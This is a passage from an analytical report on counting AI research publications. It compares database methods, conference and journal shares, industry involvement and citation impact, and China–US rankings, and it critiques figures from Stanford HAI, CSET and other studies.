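Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes such a count every year. For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), its team worked in five steps:

1. They took OpenAlex, which holds more than 260 million publications, and kept the English-language ones that OpenAlex classifies as computer science. OpenAlex sorts papers into about 4,500 topics with a model that uses titles, abstracts, journal names and citation links.
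2. They ran the CSO Classifier on the titles and abstracts to find the AI papers. CSO stands for Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchy of about 15,000 research topics, 2,369 of them in AI.
3. They matched the papers to dblp, first by DOI and then by title and year, because OpenAlex's own fields sometimes disagree about whether a paper appeared in a journal or at a conference.
4. They dated each paper by its most recent version.
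5. They assigned papers to countries and sectors using the authors' affiliations.

The CSO Classifier has three modules. The syntactic module looks for topics named in the text. The semantic module finds related topics that the text does not name, using word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. The post-processing module merges the two sets of topics, removes those that fit poorly with the rest, and adds the broader areas above the remaining topics in the hierarchy. A paper that mentions only "convolutional neural networks" can therefore count as both machine learning and AI.

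The classifier does not learn from labelled examples, so its makers can add topics to the hierarchy without collecting training papers. The January 2025 version added more than 150 AI topics. But Stanford HAI's appendix on the method gives no precision or recall, so readers cannot tell how many of the papers the classifier selects are about AI.

### CSET's classifier

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, trained its classifier on the subject categories that researchers choose when they post papers on arXiv. Volunteer editors check these choices. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, counted six of the 40 computer science categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. Papers in any of these were positive examples,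 and all other arXiv papers were negative ones. The team fine-tuned SPECTER, a language model made for scientific papers, on these examples and then applied it to English titles and abstracts from other sources.

They tested the classifier on 234,353 arXiv papers held out from the training data, 37,136 of which were AI papers. Precision was 89% and recall 87%. False positives and missed papers nearly cancel out in a total count, because the number of papers flagged is 0.87 ÷ 0.89, or 98%, of the true number.

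The result may not carry over to other literature, such as CSET's merged corpus, which combines six sources, including Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, and removes duplicates. The classifier flagged 2.71 million of the corpus's 72.6 million publications since 2010. Schoeberl and colleagues could not measure the classifier's precision on this corpus because nobody has labelled the papers.

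The classifier's precision falls when AI papers are a smaller share of the corpus. In the arXiv test 16% of papers were about AI, and the published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the rest. The full corpus has roughly 62 million English-language publications. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the non-AI papers there too, about 1.2 million of the 2.71 million flagged papers would be mistakes, and precision would be 55%. This is probably too pessimistic, because most of arXiv is mathematics, physics and computer science, which are harder to tell apart from AI than history or surgery. If the rate were 0.5%, precision would be about 89%. Labelling a few hundred flagged papers by hand would show which figure is closer.

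Schoeberl and colleagues compared the classifier with three other methods. The first searches for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords. The second uses the fields of study from Microsoft Academic Graph. The third groups papers into clusters by citation links and counts every paper in a mostly AI cluster as an AI paper.

| Method | Papers found in the merged corpus | Recall on arXiv | Recall at 13 leading conferences |
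|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 2.72 million | 64% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 72% | 76% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 87% | 81% |

The classifier had an advantage on the conference papers because its training data included many of them. But not every paper at these conferences is about AI. For example, the classifier rejected a 2013 World Wide Web conference paper on Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. It also rejected a NeurIPS paper on optimisation, a topic that many machine-learning researchers would consider part of their field.

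Of the five million papers flagged by at least one of the four methods, only about 595,000 were flagged by all four. The keyword search and the classifier gave totals within 10% of each other, but only about half of the papers on each list were also on the other. Two studies can therefore report similar sizes for the field while describing quite different sets of papers.

### Where AI papers appeared in 2024

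Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 41% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex. The share published at conferences fell from 36.6% to 23.8%, but the number of conference papers rose from roughly 37,000 to 62,000.

AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS grew much faster, but their 12,026 main-track papers in 2024 equal only about a fifth of the number of AI conference papers in the index and less than 5% of the number of all its AI publications. W in the formula for coverage bias is therefore about 0.05, so a study that uses these five conferences to describe all AI research will be wrong by about 95% of the difference between them and the rest of the field. W is approximate because OpenAlex may lack some of the 12,026 papers, but even if W were 0.1, the error would be 90% of the difference.

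The report is inconsistent about journals. Its text gives them 62.8% of AI publications in 2024, but its chart shows a much lower number:

| Type of venue | Publications in the chart | Share of the 257,890 total | Share in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 124,000 | 48% | 62.8% |
| Preprint repository | 62,520 | 24% | – |
| Conference | 62,030 | 24% | 23.8% |
| Book | 13,040 | 5% | – |
| Other | 1,540 | 0.6% | – |
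| Dissertation | 760 | 0.3% | – |

If journals and conferences accounted for 62.8% and 23.8% of publications, only about 35,000 would remain for all the other types, but the chart shows 62,520 in repositories alone. A smaller problem is that the chart's six types add up to 263,890, exactly 6,000 more than the total. Such a round difference suggests an error in one of the values. If the error is in the journal figure, journals had 118,000 papers, or 46%.

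The appendix does not explain the mismatch. The matching with dblp may have caused it, since Bouma-Sims found that dblp labels arXiv preprints as journal papers. The text would be correct if about 38,000 of the preprints in the chart were counted as journal papers instead, but this explanation is a guess. The conference share is about 24% in either version. For journals, 48% is the safer figure because it comes with a count that readers can check.

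### Three estimates of the conference share

Other studies give conferences a much larger share:

| | Stanford HAI | *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* | Ermolayeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference share | 24% | 50% | 67% |
| Years | 2024 | 1990–2021 | 2011–2020 |
| Database | OpenAlex | Microsoft Academic Graph | Scopus |
| What counts as AI | Computer science papers that a classifier selects | Papers in 41 conferences and 139 journals | Publications in Scopus's "Artificial Intelligence" field |
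| Preprints | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

The 67% figure comes from *Statistical model and method for analyzing AI conference rankings* (Ermolayeva, Birukou and colleagues, 2023), which compared Chinese and American conference papers. In Scopus, conference papers made up 62% of China's AI publications and 66% of those from the United States, so the rest of the world must publish an even larger share of its AI work at conferences.

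Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Excluding preprints, books and the other small categories from Stanford HAI's chart raises the conference share from 24% to 33%.

The years covered also affect the conference share, because journals have long been gaining on conferences. In the corpus of 41 conferences and 139 journals, the annual number of journal papers grew 18-fold over three decades, while the number of conference papers grew eightfold. If conferences had started with two thirds of the papers, they would have ended with 47%. The conference share for 2024 should therefore be lower than one that pools earlier years. In Stanford HAI's own series, going back to 2013 adds 13 points to the share.

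The remaining difference depends mostly on which journals are counted. The corpus includes only journals in the AI category of *Journal Citation Reports*, a commercial directory of journals, and Scopus assigns subject fields to whole journals and proceedings rather than to single papers. Both approaches miss AI papers in engineering or medical journals that are not classed as AI journals. Stanford HAI's classifier can find such a paper if OpenAlex classifies its topic as computer science. The 50% would also have risen or fallen if the researchers had included more conferences or more journals in their two lists.

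The databases differ in size. Haupka, Culbert and colleagues (2024) compared five of them and found 69.5 million publications with a DOI in OpenAlex for 2012 to 2022, but 31.9 million in Scopus. Scopus selects the journals and proceedings it indexes, while OpenAlex also includes preprint servers. Each of the three percentages estimates the conference share for a different population, and none is the true share for AI research in general, so quoting one without its definition can mislead.

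### Missing and mislabelled conference papers

A database can hold a conference paper without recording where it appeared. The clearest evidence comes from *MasterSet* (2026), a collection of papers for testing citation-recommendation software. Researchers building it searched Semantic Scholar for every paper from AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, year by year, and compared the results with the official proceedings. For every conference and year, the results omitted some main-conference papers and included records that did not belong, such as workshop papers, whole volumes of proceedings listed as single papers, and duplicates caused by mix-ups between preprints and their published versions. The discrepancies grew with the size of the conference and were worst for 2024 and 2025, because Semantic Scholar had not yet added many of those years' papers.

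This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who matched almost all of their conference papers to Semantic Scholar. The difference is probably that they searched for titles from the official proceedings, which works even if a record names the wrong venue or none. A broad database count sorts papers by venue, so it finds only correctly labelled records. Ma and colleagues' data also stopped at 2024, so they avoided the papers from 2025.

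Comparable tests of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science against the proceedings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are hard to find. The indirect evidence on OpenAlex is discouraging. Li and colleagues matched papers to OpenAlex by DOI and lost many from those three conferences. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) reports that conference names in OpenAlex are often missing or ambiguous. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports the same problem for both conference and journal names in a later snapshot. It combined OpenAlex with dblp to recover the names, which produced 3.7 million matched papers.

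Haupka and colleagues compared the labels across databases. About 14% of the publications in their OpenAlex data had no venue type, and the other databases classified many of these as conference papers. OpenAlex labelled almost a million publications from 2012 to 2022 as conference papers, and had about five million articles with no venue type. If a fifth of those articles came from conferences, the true number of conference papers would be about twice the labelled number. The comparison covers only publications with DOIs, so it excludes ICLR and ICML papers, which have none.

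Web of Science has no publication type for conference proceedings and files them as books, book series or journals. An analyst who relies on its publication type field will count some conference papers as journal papers. Waltman also cites research on human-computer interaction that found Scopus covered more conference proceedings than Web of Science.

A database with broader coverage can still label papers poorly. Ermolayeva and colleagues searched Scopus for each conference by name within the AI field and found only 11 papers in ten years from ICPR, a large biennial pattern recognition conference. Scopus presumably filed most of ICPR's proceedings under other subjects, so a count that relies on the AI field would miss them. The researchers also extracted their records by hand, and they give the number of AAAI papers as 8,491 in the table for China but 7,815 in the table for the United States.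 Neither problem changes the 67%, which they calculated from the AI field as a whole.

Missing conference labels could make Stanford HAI's 24% too low. If none of the 12,026 papers from the five leading conferences had a conference label, correcting this would raise the share to at most 29%. Missing labels on papers from smaller conferences could raise it further, since these conferences publish most AI conference papers. The matching with dblp should already have fixed many missing labels, though the report does not state how many papers were matched.

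### Preprints and published versions

Database counts can include the same research twice. OpenAlex tries to prevent this by comparing records and grouping versions of the same paper. Haupka and colleagues found that Scopus, Web of Science and Semantic Scholar sometimes hold several unlinked records of one document. Any method that relies on titles can fail when authors rename a paper between the preprint and the final version.

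Duplicate records change shares as well as totals. Suppose a field published 100 journal papers and 100 conference papers, and 60 of the conference papers also had separate preprint records. Counting every record would make the conference share appear to be 100 out of 260, or 38%, instead of 50%.

The AI Index includes 62,520 publications from repositories for 2024. Some are preprints that never appeared elsewhere, some may duplicate published papers, and others were waiting for publication when the team collected the data. If half were duplicates, removing them would lower the total from 258,000 to about 227,000 and raise the conference share to 27%. If all of them eventually appeared at conferences, which is unrealistic, the share would be 48%. Stanford HAI warns that publication delays may affect the latest year, but they cannot explain the whole decline in the conference share, which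 began long before 2024.

Dating papers by their latest version also shifts some to later years. A preprint from 2022 that a journal publishes in 2024 counts towards 2024, so the figure for 2022 can fall in a later edition of the index.

Missing preprints can also distort the growth rate. In a post to the OpenAlex user forum, Miura (2025) calculated that OpenAlex lacked about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021. Miura suggested this might be because arXiv did not yet give its papers DOIs in those years. A count of preprints based on these data will start too low and overstate growth.

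### Languages, disciplines and affiliations

Broad counts also leave out some non-English literature. The AI Index covers only English-language publications, and CSET's classifier works only on English text. About 15% of the publications in CSET's merged corpus have neither a title nor an abstract in English. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend a keyword search for Chinese text but did not test its accuracy.

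Many readers see CSET's figures on the website Our World in Data, which has published them in two series with different coverage. *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) covered English- and Chinese-language work, including books and theses. *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and according to its notes, the underlying sources lack many Chinese journals. A reader who compares the two series may mistake the change in coverage for a change in research. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that even when OpenAlex indexes Chinese journal articles, its records often lack volume, issue and page numbers, which makes them harder to match with other databases.

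The AI Index also counts only computer science papers. A paper that uses a neural network to read X-rays is in the total if OpenAlex assigns it to a computer science topic, but not if OpenAlex assigns it to radiology. For the chapter on science, Stanford HAI instead searched Web of Science for seven terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", in subjects from chemistry to medicine. Adding those papers to the 258,000 would not give a total for all AI research, because the definitions differ and some papers may be in both sets.

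Missing affiliations are the most serious gap for studies of countries and companies. In the AI Index, the country is unknown for 39.3% of AI publications from 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's metadata. A country with a recorded share of 10% could in principle have a true share of up to 49%. The index's breakdown by sector leaves out publications without a known affiliation.

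Country information is unlikely to be missing at random. In CSET's data, the country was unknown for 35% of arXiv papers but only 13% of papers at leading conferences. Analysts who exclude papers with unknown countries therefore lose a larger share of preprints than of conference papers, which skews a sample meant to cover the whole field towards the leading conferences.

Coverage also varies between those conferences. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a database with institutional data for nearly all of its AAAI papers, 74% of those from NeurIPS and ICLR, 70% from ICML, 35% from ACL and 17% from the robotics conference ICRA. Its makers rank institutions using only conferences with more than 50% coverage. They mention that this excludes ICRA, but it also excludes ACL, so universities that specialise in language research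 will rank too low. Researchers who study a few conferences can avoid much of this problem by taking affiliations from the papers, as Yamauchi and Katsurai did, but that is much harder for 258,000 publications from thousands of sources.

### Using database counts as weights

Databases are most useful for estimating how large the parts of the literature are, and even imperfect figures can help there. The stratified sample described earlier used invented shares for each kind of venue. Replacing them with those in the AI Index chart, leaving out books and other small categories, gives:

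| Stratum | Share of AI papers | Papers with code (invented) | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| Five leading conferences | 5% | 70% | 3 points |
| Other conferences | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| Preprints only | 25% | 50% | 13 points |
| All | 100% | | 32% |

Using the journal and conference shares from the report's text and treating everything else as preprints would give an estimate of 28%, so the mismatch in the journal figures changes the answer by about four points. A study of the five leading conferences alone would give 70%, so even the less reliable weights remove most of the error in this example.

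Researchers can correct the database's labels as they read the sampled papers. If 30 of 100 sampled "preprints" turn out to be conference papers, they can count 30% of the preprint stratum as conference papers and recalculate. They can also search the database for a few hundred titles from official proceedings to see how many it contains and how many it labels correctly.

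## Industry's share and influence, measured on different samples

Färber and Tampakis found that companies took part in 18.5% of the papers at five leading AI conferences, but in only about 7% of a sample that also covered journals and smaller conferences. They applied the same method to both samples, so their study directly tests how the choice of venues changes a conclusion about industry. Most other researchers have used a single sample, and they disagree about whether company papers attract more citations than university papers.

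### Four earlier studies

Ahmed and Wahed studied whether deep learning had brought more companies into AI research. They chose top venues because they thought these set the research agenda, and compared ten AI conferences with 47 other computing conferences that deep learning had hardly affected. For each AI conference, they weighted the other conferences so that their combined number of company papers followed a similar path before 2012. They attributed any gap that opened after 2012 to deep learning.

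On average, companies published about 47 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicted, or about 20 more when the ten largest technology companies are excluded. The world's top 50 universities published about 40 more than predicted, while those ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed found no similar increase when they ran the test on software-engineering conferences, which makes a fault in the method less likely.

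These totals count every company-involved paper in full. When Ahmed and Wahed divided credit for each paper among its authors, the gain for companies fell from 47 papers to 26. They did not study citations, so their results show participation but not influence.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the affiliations in 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR between 2015 and 2019 for the names of universities and companies. The share of company-only papers stayed level, while the share of mixed papers, which have authors from both, rose by 3.6 percentage points a year. Company-only papers had a higher median number of citations than university papers in every year. They also took up two fashionable topics, adversarial methods and reinforcement learning, about two years before university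 papers did.

The name lists put some papers in the wrong group. The academic list includes the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but not the Georgia Institute of Technology, so a joint paper by Georgia Tech and Facebook could count as company-only. The company list includes the Vector Institute, a Canadian non-profit that opened in 2017. Papers by university researchers who are also affiliated with it would count as mixed, which may explain a little of the rise in mixed papers.

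In *The rise of corporate science in AI*, Hartmann and Henkel (2020) found no citation advantage for companies. According to Färber and Tampakis, the study covered about 15,000 papers from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016, and Hartmann and Henkel sorted the institutions by hand.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used about 90,000 arXiv preprints instead of conference papers. Preprints with a company author had higher mean and median citation counts than the rest. The advantage remained after controlling for year, number of institutions and topic. Topic matters because companies concentrated on areas such as language and vision, where any paper may attract more citations.

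### One method applied to two samples

Färber and Tampakis objected that most of this work covered a few selected conferences and ignored journals and smaller meetings. They built a broader sample in four steps:

1. They took the 4.4 million papers that Microsoft Academic Graph assigned to artificial intelligence and removed those for which the database gave a confidence score of zero. About 520,000 remained.
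2. They linked the authors to institutions in GRID, a public register of research organisations. This worked for about 315,000 papers.
3. They sorted the papers into three groups: university papers, company papers and mixed papers. About 230,000 papers fitted one of the groups.
4. They kept only journal and conference papers from 2012 onwards. This removed patents and other documents, which made up more than a third of the companies' output.

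They then put papers from the same five conferences that Hartmann and Henkel had studied through the same steps.

For citations, they used averages and a percentile-rank score. They ranked all the papers in a sample by citations and gave each a value from 1 to 6:

| Position in the sample | Value |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 1 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 2 |
| 75th to 90th | 3 |
| 90th to 95th | 4 |
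| 95th to 99th | 5 |
| Top 1% | 6 |

A group's score is the average value of its papers. If p(x) is the share of the group's papers with value x, then:

Score = Σ x × p(x)

A group whose papers are spread across the classes in the same proportions as the whole sample (50%, 25%, 15%, 5%, 4% and 1%) scores 1.91. A paper with 15,000 citations adds no more to the score than any other paper in the top 1%.

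| | Broad sample | Five conferences |
|---|---|---|
| University papers | 72,000 | 19,800 |
| Mixed papers | 3,800 | 3,300 |
| Company papers | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| **Company-involved share** | **6.9%** | **18.5%** |
| Mean citations, university | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Mean citations, mixed | 70 | 37.6 |
| Mean citations, company | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Percentile-rank score, university | about 1.91 | 1.88 |
| Percentile-rank score, mixed | 2.67 | 2.21 |
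| Percentile-rank score, company | 2.34 | 2.11 |

The company-involved share includes both mixed and company papers. It is 2.7 times as high at the five conferences as in the broad sample, so using those conferences to estimate industry's share of AI papers in general would probably give a figure that is far too high.

Company papers were cited more than university papers in both samples, but the gap was larger in the broad one. Company papers there averaged 4.9 times as many citations as university papers, compared with 3.3 times at the five conferences. The difference in percentile-rank score was also larger in the broad sample (0.43) than at the five conferences (0.23). Adding journals and smaller conferences therefore makes industry papers look less common but more influential on average.

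These two effects partly cancel out in the share of all citations that went to company-involved papers. Multiplying the number of papers by their mean citations puts that share at about 24% in the broad sample and 31% at the five conferences. The conferences therefore overstate industry's share of citations by about 7 percentage points, but its share of papers by nearly 12. This fits the argument that leading conferences are a better guide to influence than to the make-up of the field.

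Subtracting the conference figures from the broad ones is not a reliable way to learn about journals and smaller conferences, because Färber and Tampakis do not show that the smaller sample lies inside the larger one. It appears not to, since subtraction would leave 500 mixed papers with an average of more than 280 citations each, which is hard to believe for work outside the leading conferences.

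### How broad the broad sample is

The broad sample covers many more venues than the conference studies but contains only a small part of AI research. Its 77,300 papers span almost a decade, yet they number fewer than the AI publications Stanford HAI counted in 2013 alone.

Much of the loss comes from missing affiliations. More than half of the authors in the AI papers had no affiliation listed in the database, and Färber and Tampakis could not match about 20% of the rest to GRID. As a result, about 40% of the papers dropped out at the second step. If companies took part in the dropped papers twice as often as in the rest, their true share would be nearly 10% instead of 7%.

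Some errors remain among the papers they kept. A paper with a university author and a company author looks like a university paper if the company author's affiliation is missing. This makes companies look less active than they are in both samples, and could affect the comparison between the samples if the database has better records for some venues than for others.

### A few papers with enormous citation counts

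At the five conferences, the median company paper and the median university paper each had five citations. The large difference in means comes from the most cited papers. One company paper had 13,138 citations, which adds about 11 to the mean for the 1,200 company papers.

The company average is also imprecise. With a standard deviation of 633 citations, its 95% margin of error is roughly 36 either way, although the formula is only approximate for such skewed data. The near match between 83.6 and 80.1 could easily be a coincidence. The university average at the conferences is more precise, at about 24 plus or minus 5, because it is based on many more papers.

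In the broad sample, companies also have a higher median citation count than universities. Google published 222 of the company papers, about one in seven, and received most of the citations. When Färber and Tampakis removed Google's papers, the companies' mean citation count halved to 41.3, but their median was still five, compared with three for universities. Removing the three most productive companies lowered the mean to 24.3 and the median to four. The companies' lead therefore does not depend on Google alone, though a few companies account for much of its size.

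Companies' choice of venues could explain part of this lead. Suppose every paper at a leading conference received 50 citations and every other paper received 10, whoever wrote it. If universities published 20% of their papers at leading conferences and companies published 70%, the averages would be 18 and 38. Companies would appear to have about twice the influence, although their papers did no better than university papers at the same venue. Looking only at leading conferences removes some of this effect, which may be why the gap is smaller there. Removing the rest would require comparing papers within each venue and year.

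Färber and Tampakis found a similar pattern in online attention, which they measured with a score that combines mentions in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media. Among the roughly 13,000 papers with a score, the mean was 28.6 for company papers and about 12 for university papers, but the median was 3 for both.

### Why the citation results disagree

| Study | Sample | Years | Citations of company papers, compared with others |
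|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and Henkel | Five conferences | 2004–2016 | About the same |
| Hagendorff and Meding | NeurIPS, ICML, CVPR | 2015–2019 | Higher median in every year |
| Klinger and colleagues | arXiv preprints | Up to 2020 | Higher mean and median |
| Färber and Tampakis | Five conferences | 2012–2021 | Higher mean, equal median |
| Färber and Tampakis | Journals and conferences | 2012–2021 | Higher mean and median |

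The most likely reason Hartmann and Henkel found no citation advantage is the years they studied. Färber and Tampakis found one at the same five conferences in a later period. In their broad sample, papers from 2012 had nearly the same average citations in all three groups, and the gap opened with papers from 2013. Most of the years Hartmann and Henkel covered were before 2013, and the most recent papers in their sample had had little time to attract citations.

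The advantage also appears among preprints and in the broad sample, so the venues seem to affect its size but not its direction.

A difference in measures may explain why Hagendorff and Meding found higher medians for companies at three conferences while Färber and Tampakis found equal medians at five. Hagendorff and Meding compared papers from the same year, whereas Färber and Tampakis pooled almost ten years. If company papers were newer on average, pooling could hide a lead that companies had in each separate year. The two studies also used different conferences and different ways of identifying companies, so testing this explanation would require yearly medians for the five conferences.

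Company research does not appear to have this advantage in every field. Färber and Tampakis applied the same steps to about 122,000 electrical engineering papers. Company papers averaged 7.4 citations and university papers 8.3, with a median of two for both. Companies contributed to about 10% of these papers, a larger share than in the broad AI sample.

None of these studies shows that company affiliation makes a paper more influential. Companies hire successful academics, as Hagendorff and Meding point out, and those researchers might have written highly cited papers anywhere. Färber and Tampakis cite work by Jurowetzki and colleagues in which AI researchers' citations initially rose after they moved to industry, which suggests that hiring is not the whole explanation. Companies also have more computing power and private data.

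### Funding instead of affiliation

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, measured industry's influence using the funding information that Scopus takes from papers' acknowledgements. They analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. They used ICML in place of NeurIPS, which they could not find in their version of Scopus.

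| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

About 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding. This is lower than most estimates of company involvement at leading conferences, partly because the two measures count different papers. Researchers paid by a company may not name it in their acknowledgements, so some papers written entirely by company staff were probably counted as having no recorded funding. A university paper can also acknowledge company money without having a company author. Hagendorff and Meding found company names in the acknowledgements of 15% to 20% of university papers.

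The medians show a clear advantage for industry-funded papers. The headline comparison, that 12% of them had high citation impact against 4% and 2% in the other groups, is much weaker evidence. Those percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, which tends to give smaller groups higher percentages. If a group of 100 papers has 10 with at least 10 citations, five of which have at least 20, its index is about 10, or 10% of its papers. Four such groups combined have 20 papers with at least 20 citations, so their index is about 20, or only 5% of 400 papers, even though the papers are the same.

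Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. Funding type is therefore a weak predictor of how many citations any one paper will receive, even though the group averages differ.

The "greater insularity" in the title also needs qualification. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than expected from the average across funding types, but the preference for same-group citations was even stronger in the other two groups.

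### Signs of a peak around 2020

At the ten conferences, the share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies may be moving to preprints and their own websites, where they have published reports on major language models.

Yamauchi and Katsurai found a similar turn at AAAI and IJCAI, where the share of mixed papers rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 and 2021, and then fell. This matches the yearly counts by Coakley and colleagues, in which industry participation at five conferences was highest between 2018 and 2021. The studies share several venues, so they are not fully independent, but they identified industry's role in three different ways.

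Yamauchi and Katsurai's trend is more reliable than their total. Of 20,549 papers, they counted 1,919 as mixed and 18,353 as having no company authors, which leaves 277 company-only papers and a company-involved share of about 11%. Coakley and colleagues checked 160 random papers by hand and found an industry author on 68, or 43%. Their sample also included ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but about 60% of the papers from those three conferences would need an industry author for both results to be right. Ahmed and Wahed's 2019 figures were 30% for ICML and 35% for NeurIPS. Yamauchi and Katsurai probably missed many company papers, perhaps because their software failed to extract some affiliations.

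Companies also rank differently in their data. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint university-company papers at AAAI and IJCAI, Alibaba had 544, and Google had 57. In Färber and Tampakis's list of company-only papers, Google came first and Alibaba was not in the top ten. The rankings differ partly because the studies cover different venues and partly because one counts joint papers and the other counts company-only papers. University researchers were first authors on about 80% of the joint papers in most years, so a count of joint papers includes much work that universities led.

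Industry has also produced fewer of the most influential papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications that Stanford HAI lists for each year, 17 came from industry in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. The six seem to be papers written by companies alone, since Google contributed to seven of the 100 that year. Companies may therefore be writing fewer of these papers on their own while still working on many with universities. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

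In a brief on machine-learning research, CSET likewise found that university-only papers had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited papers since 2010. Company papers could still average more citations, because universities publish so many more papers that they can fill most of the top 100 even if each one is less likely to reach it.

### Company papers at each conference

CSET counted papers from 705 companies at 13 leading conferences between 2010 and 2020. IJCAI had the most, with 5,457, followed by AAAI with 5,329 and ICML with 3,793. Computer vision conferences had fewer.

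These numbers cannot be simple counts of papers with a company author, because CSET's figure for ICML in 2020 is 1,155 and its own table shows that the conference accepted only 1,088 papers. Some papers were possibly counted more than once. The documentation for the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-Sector AI Indicators*, which come from a CSET project, defines the measure separately for each company, so a joint paper by Google and Microsoft could count twice in a total. But if about 30% of ICML papers had a company author, as in 2019, those papers would need to average three or four companies each to produce 1,155. The count may therefore also include workshop papers or records with the wrong venue.

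The counts are also not adjusted for the size of each conference. Färber and Tampakis found that companies' share of computer vision keywords was more than twice their usual share, so a low count at vision conferences does not show that companies neglect the subject.

### Industry's share of the whole field

Stanford HAI reports that industry accounted for 11.5% of AI publications with known affiliations in 2024, compared with 68.1% for academia and 12.4% for government. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that 38% of papers at leading conferences had at least one industry author in 2020.

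The second figure is more than three times the first, but the two count joint papers differently. Stanford HAI's sector shares add up to 100% even though many papers have authors from more than one sector, so the 11.5% is not the share of papers with at least one company author. Suppose 80 out of 100 papers come from universities alone, five from companies alone and 15 from both. Companies took part in 20% of the papers, but if each joint paper counts half for each side, their share is 12.5%.

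In Ahmed and Wahed's earlier study, dividing credit among authors reduced companies' gain at leading conferences by 44%, from 47 papers to 26. The same reduction would lower the 38% to about 21%, less than twice Stanford HAI's figure. The true adjustment could be larger or smaller, because Stanford HAI does not explain how it divides joint papers and the two figures are four years apart.

Färber and Tampakis's ratio of 2.7 is a better estimate of how much leading conferences overstate company involvement, because it uses the same rule and the same years for both samples. Its main weakness is the missing affiliations. Reading the affiliations from the first pages of a random sample of journal and conference papers would largely solve that problem.

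## National rankings, measured on different samples

China published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2024, but American institutions contributed to more of that year's 100 most-cited papers, according to Stanford HAI. Ermolayeva and colleagues also found that China led in total conference papers from 2011 to 2020, while the United States led at ranked conferences. At NeurIPS, 59% of a sample of authors worked in the United States in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) found that China was ahead by 2025.

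| Sample | Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2024 | Share of papers | **17.8%** | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| All AI papers, 2024 | Share of citations | **20.6%** | 12.6% | Stanford HAI |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2021 | Papers | 33 | **64** | Stanford HAI |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2024 | Papers | 41 | **46** | Stanford HAI |
| All AI conferences in Scopus, 2011–2020 | Papers | **89,791** | 54,430 | Ermolayeva and colleagues |
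| 83 ranked conferences, 2011–2020 | Papers | 12,179 | **19,120** | Ermolayeva and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Authors' workplaces | 11% | **59%** | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| NeurIPS 2022 | Authors' workplaces | 28% | **42%** | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Authors' workplaces | **41%** | 34% | Carnegie Endowment |

### All AI papers and the 100 most cited

In Stanford HAI's count for 2024, the United States came fourth in AI papers, behind China, Europe (11.1%) and India (7.6%). Europe is second only because the count treats it as one unit. If the 39.3% of papers with an unknown country were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China would have 29%, Europe 18%, and India and the United States about 12% each.

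Missing data probably do not explain China's lead over the United States. To close the gap, the American share of the unknown papers would have to be 27 percentage points higher than the Chinese share, whereas among the known papers it is 17 points lower. The order of India and the United States is uncertain because they are only a quarter of a point apart. The American share also fell by three points in 2024, when the unknown share jumped, so some of that fall may come from missing data.

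The United States' share of citations is 1.7 times its share of papers, compared with 1.2 times for China and 1.8 times for Europe. The average American paper therefore received roughly one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

Among the 100 most-cited papers, the American lead over China shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024. The remaining lead depends on whether China includes Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Some of these will also have authors from the mainland. If at least six do not, China and Hong Kong together had at least 47 papers, more than the United States.

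### Ranked and unranked conferences

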